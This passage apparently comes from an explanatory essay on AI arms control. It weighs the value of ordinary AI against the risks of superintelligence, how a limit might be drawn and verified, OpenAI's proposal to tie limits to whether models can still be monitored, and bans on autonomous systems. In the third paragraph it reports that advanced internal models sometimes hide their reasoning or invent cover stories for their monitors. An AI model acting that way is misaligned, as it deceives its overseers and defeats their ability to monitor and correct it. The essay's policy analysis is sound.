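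Ordinary AI raises A in the calculation. If it supplies 60 of the 100 points of value, the break-even risk falls from 50 to 20 per cent, or from about 1 to 0.4 per cent where L is 10,000. Ordinary AI would then make superintelligence easier to give up, as nuclear weapons did for biological weapons. The effect is weaker if a rival builds superintelligence, because ordinary AI may then be worth little to a state without it.

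Keeping the benefits of AI while giving up the dangerous systems also requires a workable line between them. In biology, the line hardly hindered medicine, although outsiders could hardly check which side of it a laboratory was on. With AI, outsiders can see a giant data centre from space, but the benefits keep growing as models approach the line. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Models that capable are the ones that worry the companies' own staff.

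OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, which scores a model on its predictions of text. The company treats this as the nearest thing it has to an IQ test for models. No score marks the start of superintelligence, so any limit would be a matter of judgement. OpenAI suggests setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. This is more sensible than a limit on size, since it concerns control directly. But Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for their monitors, so testers would have to establish that they could still monitor a system that might be misleading them.

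Another option is to forbid only systems that are smarter than people, general in their abilities and able to act on their own. A program that only designed drugs would stay legal however good it became, and so would a general assistant that needed a person to approve each step. This would preserve more of AI's value than a cap on intelligence would. However, Miotti complains that the leading companies are making their systems as autonomous as possible. They do so largely because customers will pay for software that can finish a job unattended, so a ban on autonomy would affect products that people already use.

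None of these problems rules out a limit, and governments often enforce arbitrary ones. A state that stopped well short of superintelligence would keep nearly everything AI does for people today, but it would have to stop far enough short to convince a rival that it could not quickly cross the limit. A country that held its best models just below the limit, and kept its engineers and data centres, would always be on standby, as Wheeler had wanted Pine Bluff to be. Its models could also help with the research needed to go further. To reassure a rival, it would have to give up some ordinary AI or let inspectors see how it was using what it kept.
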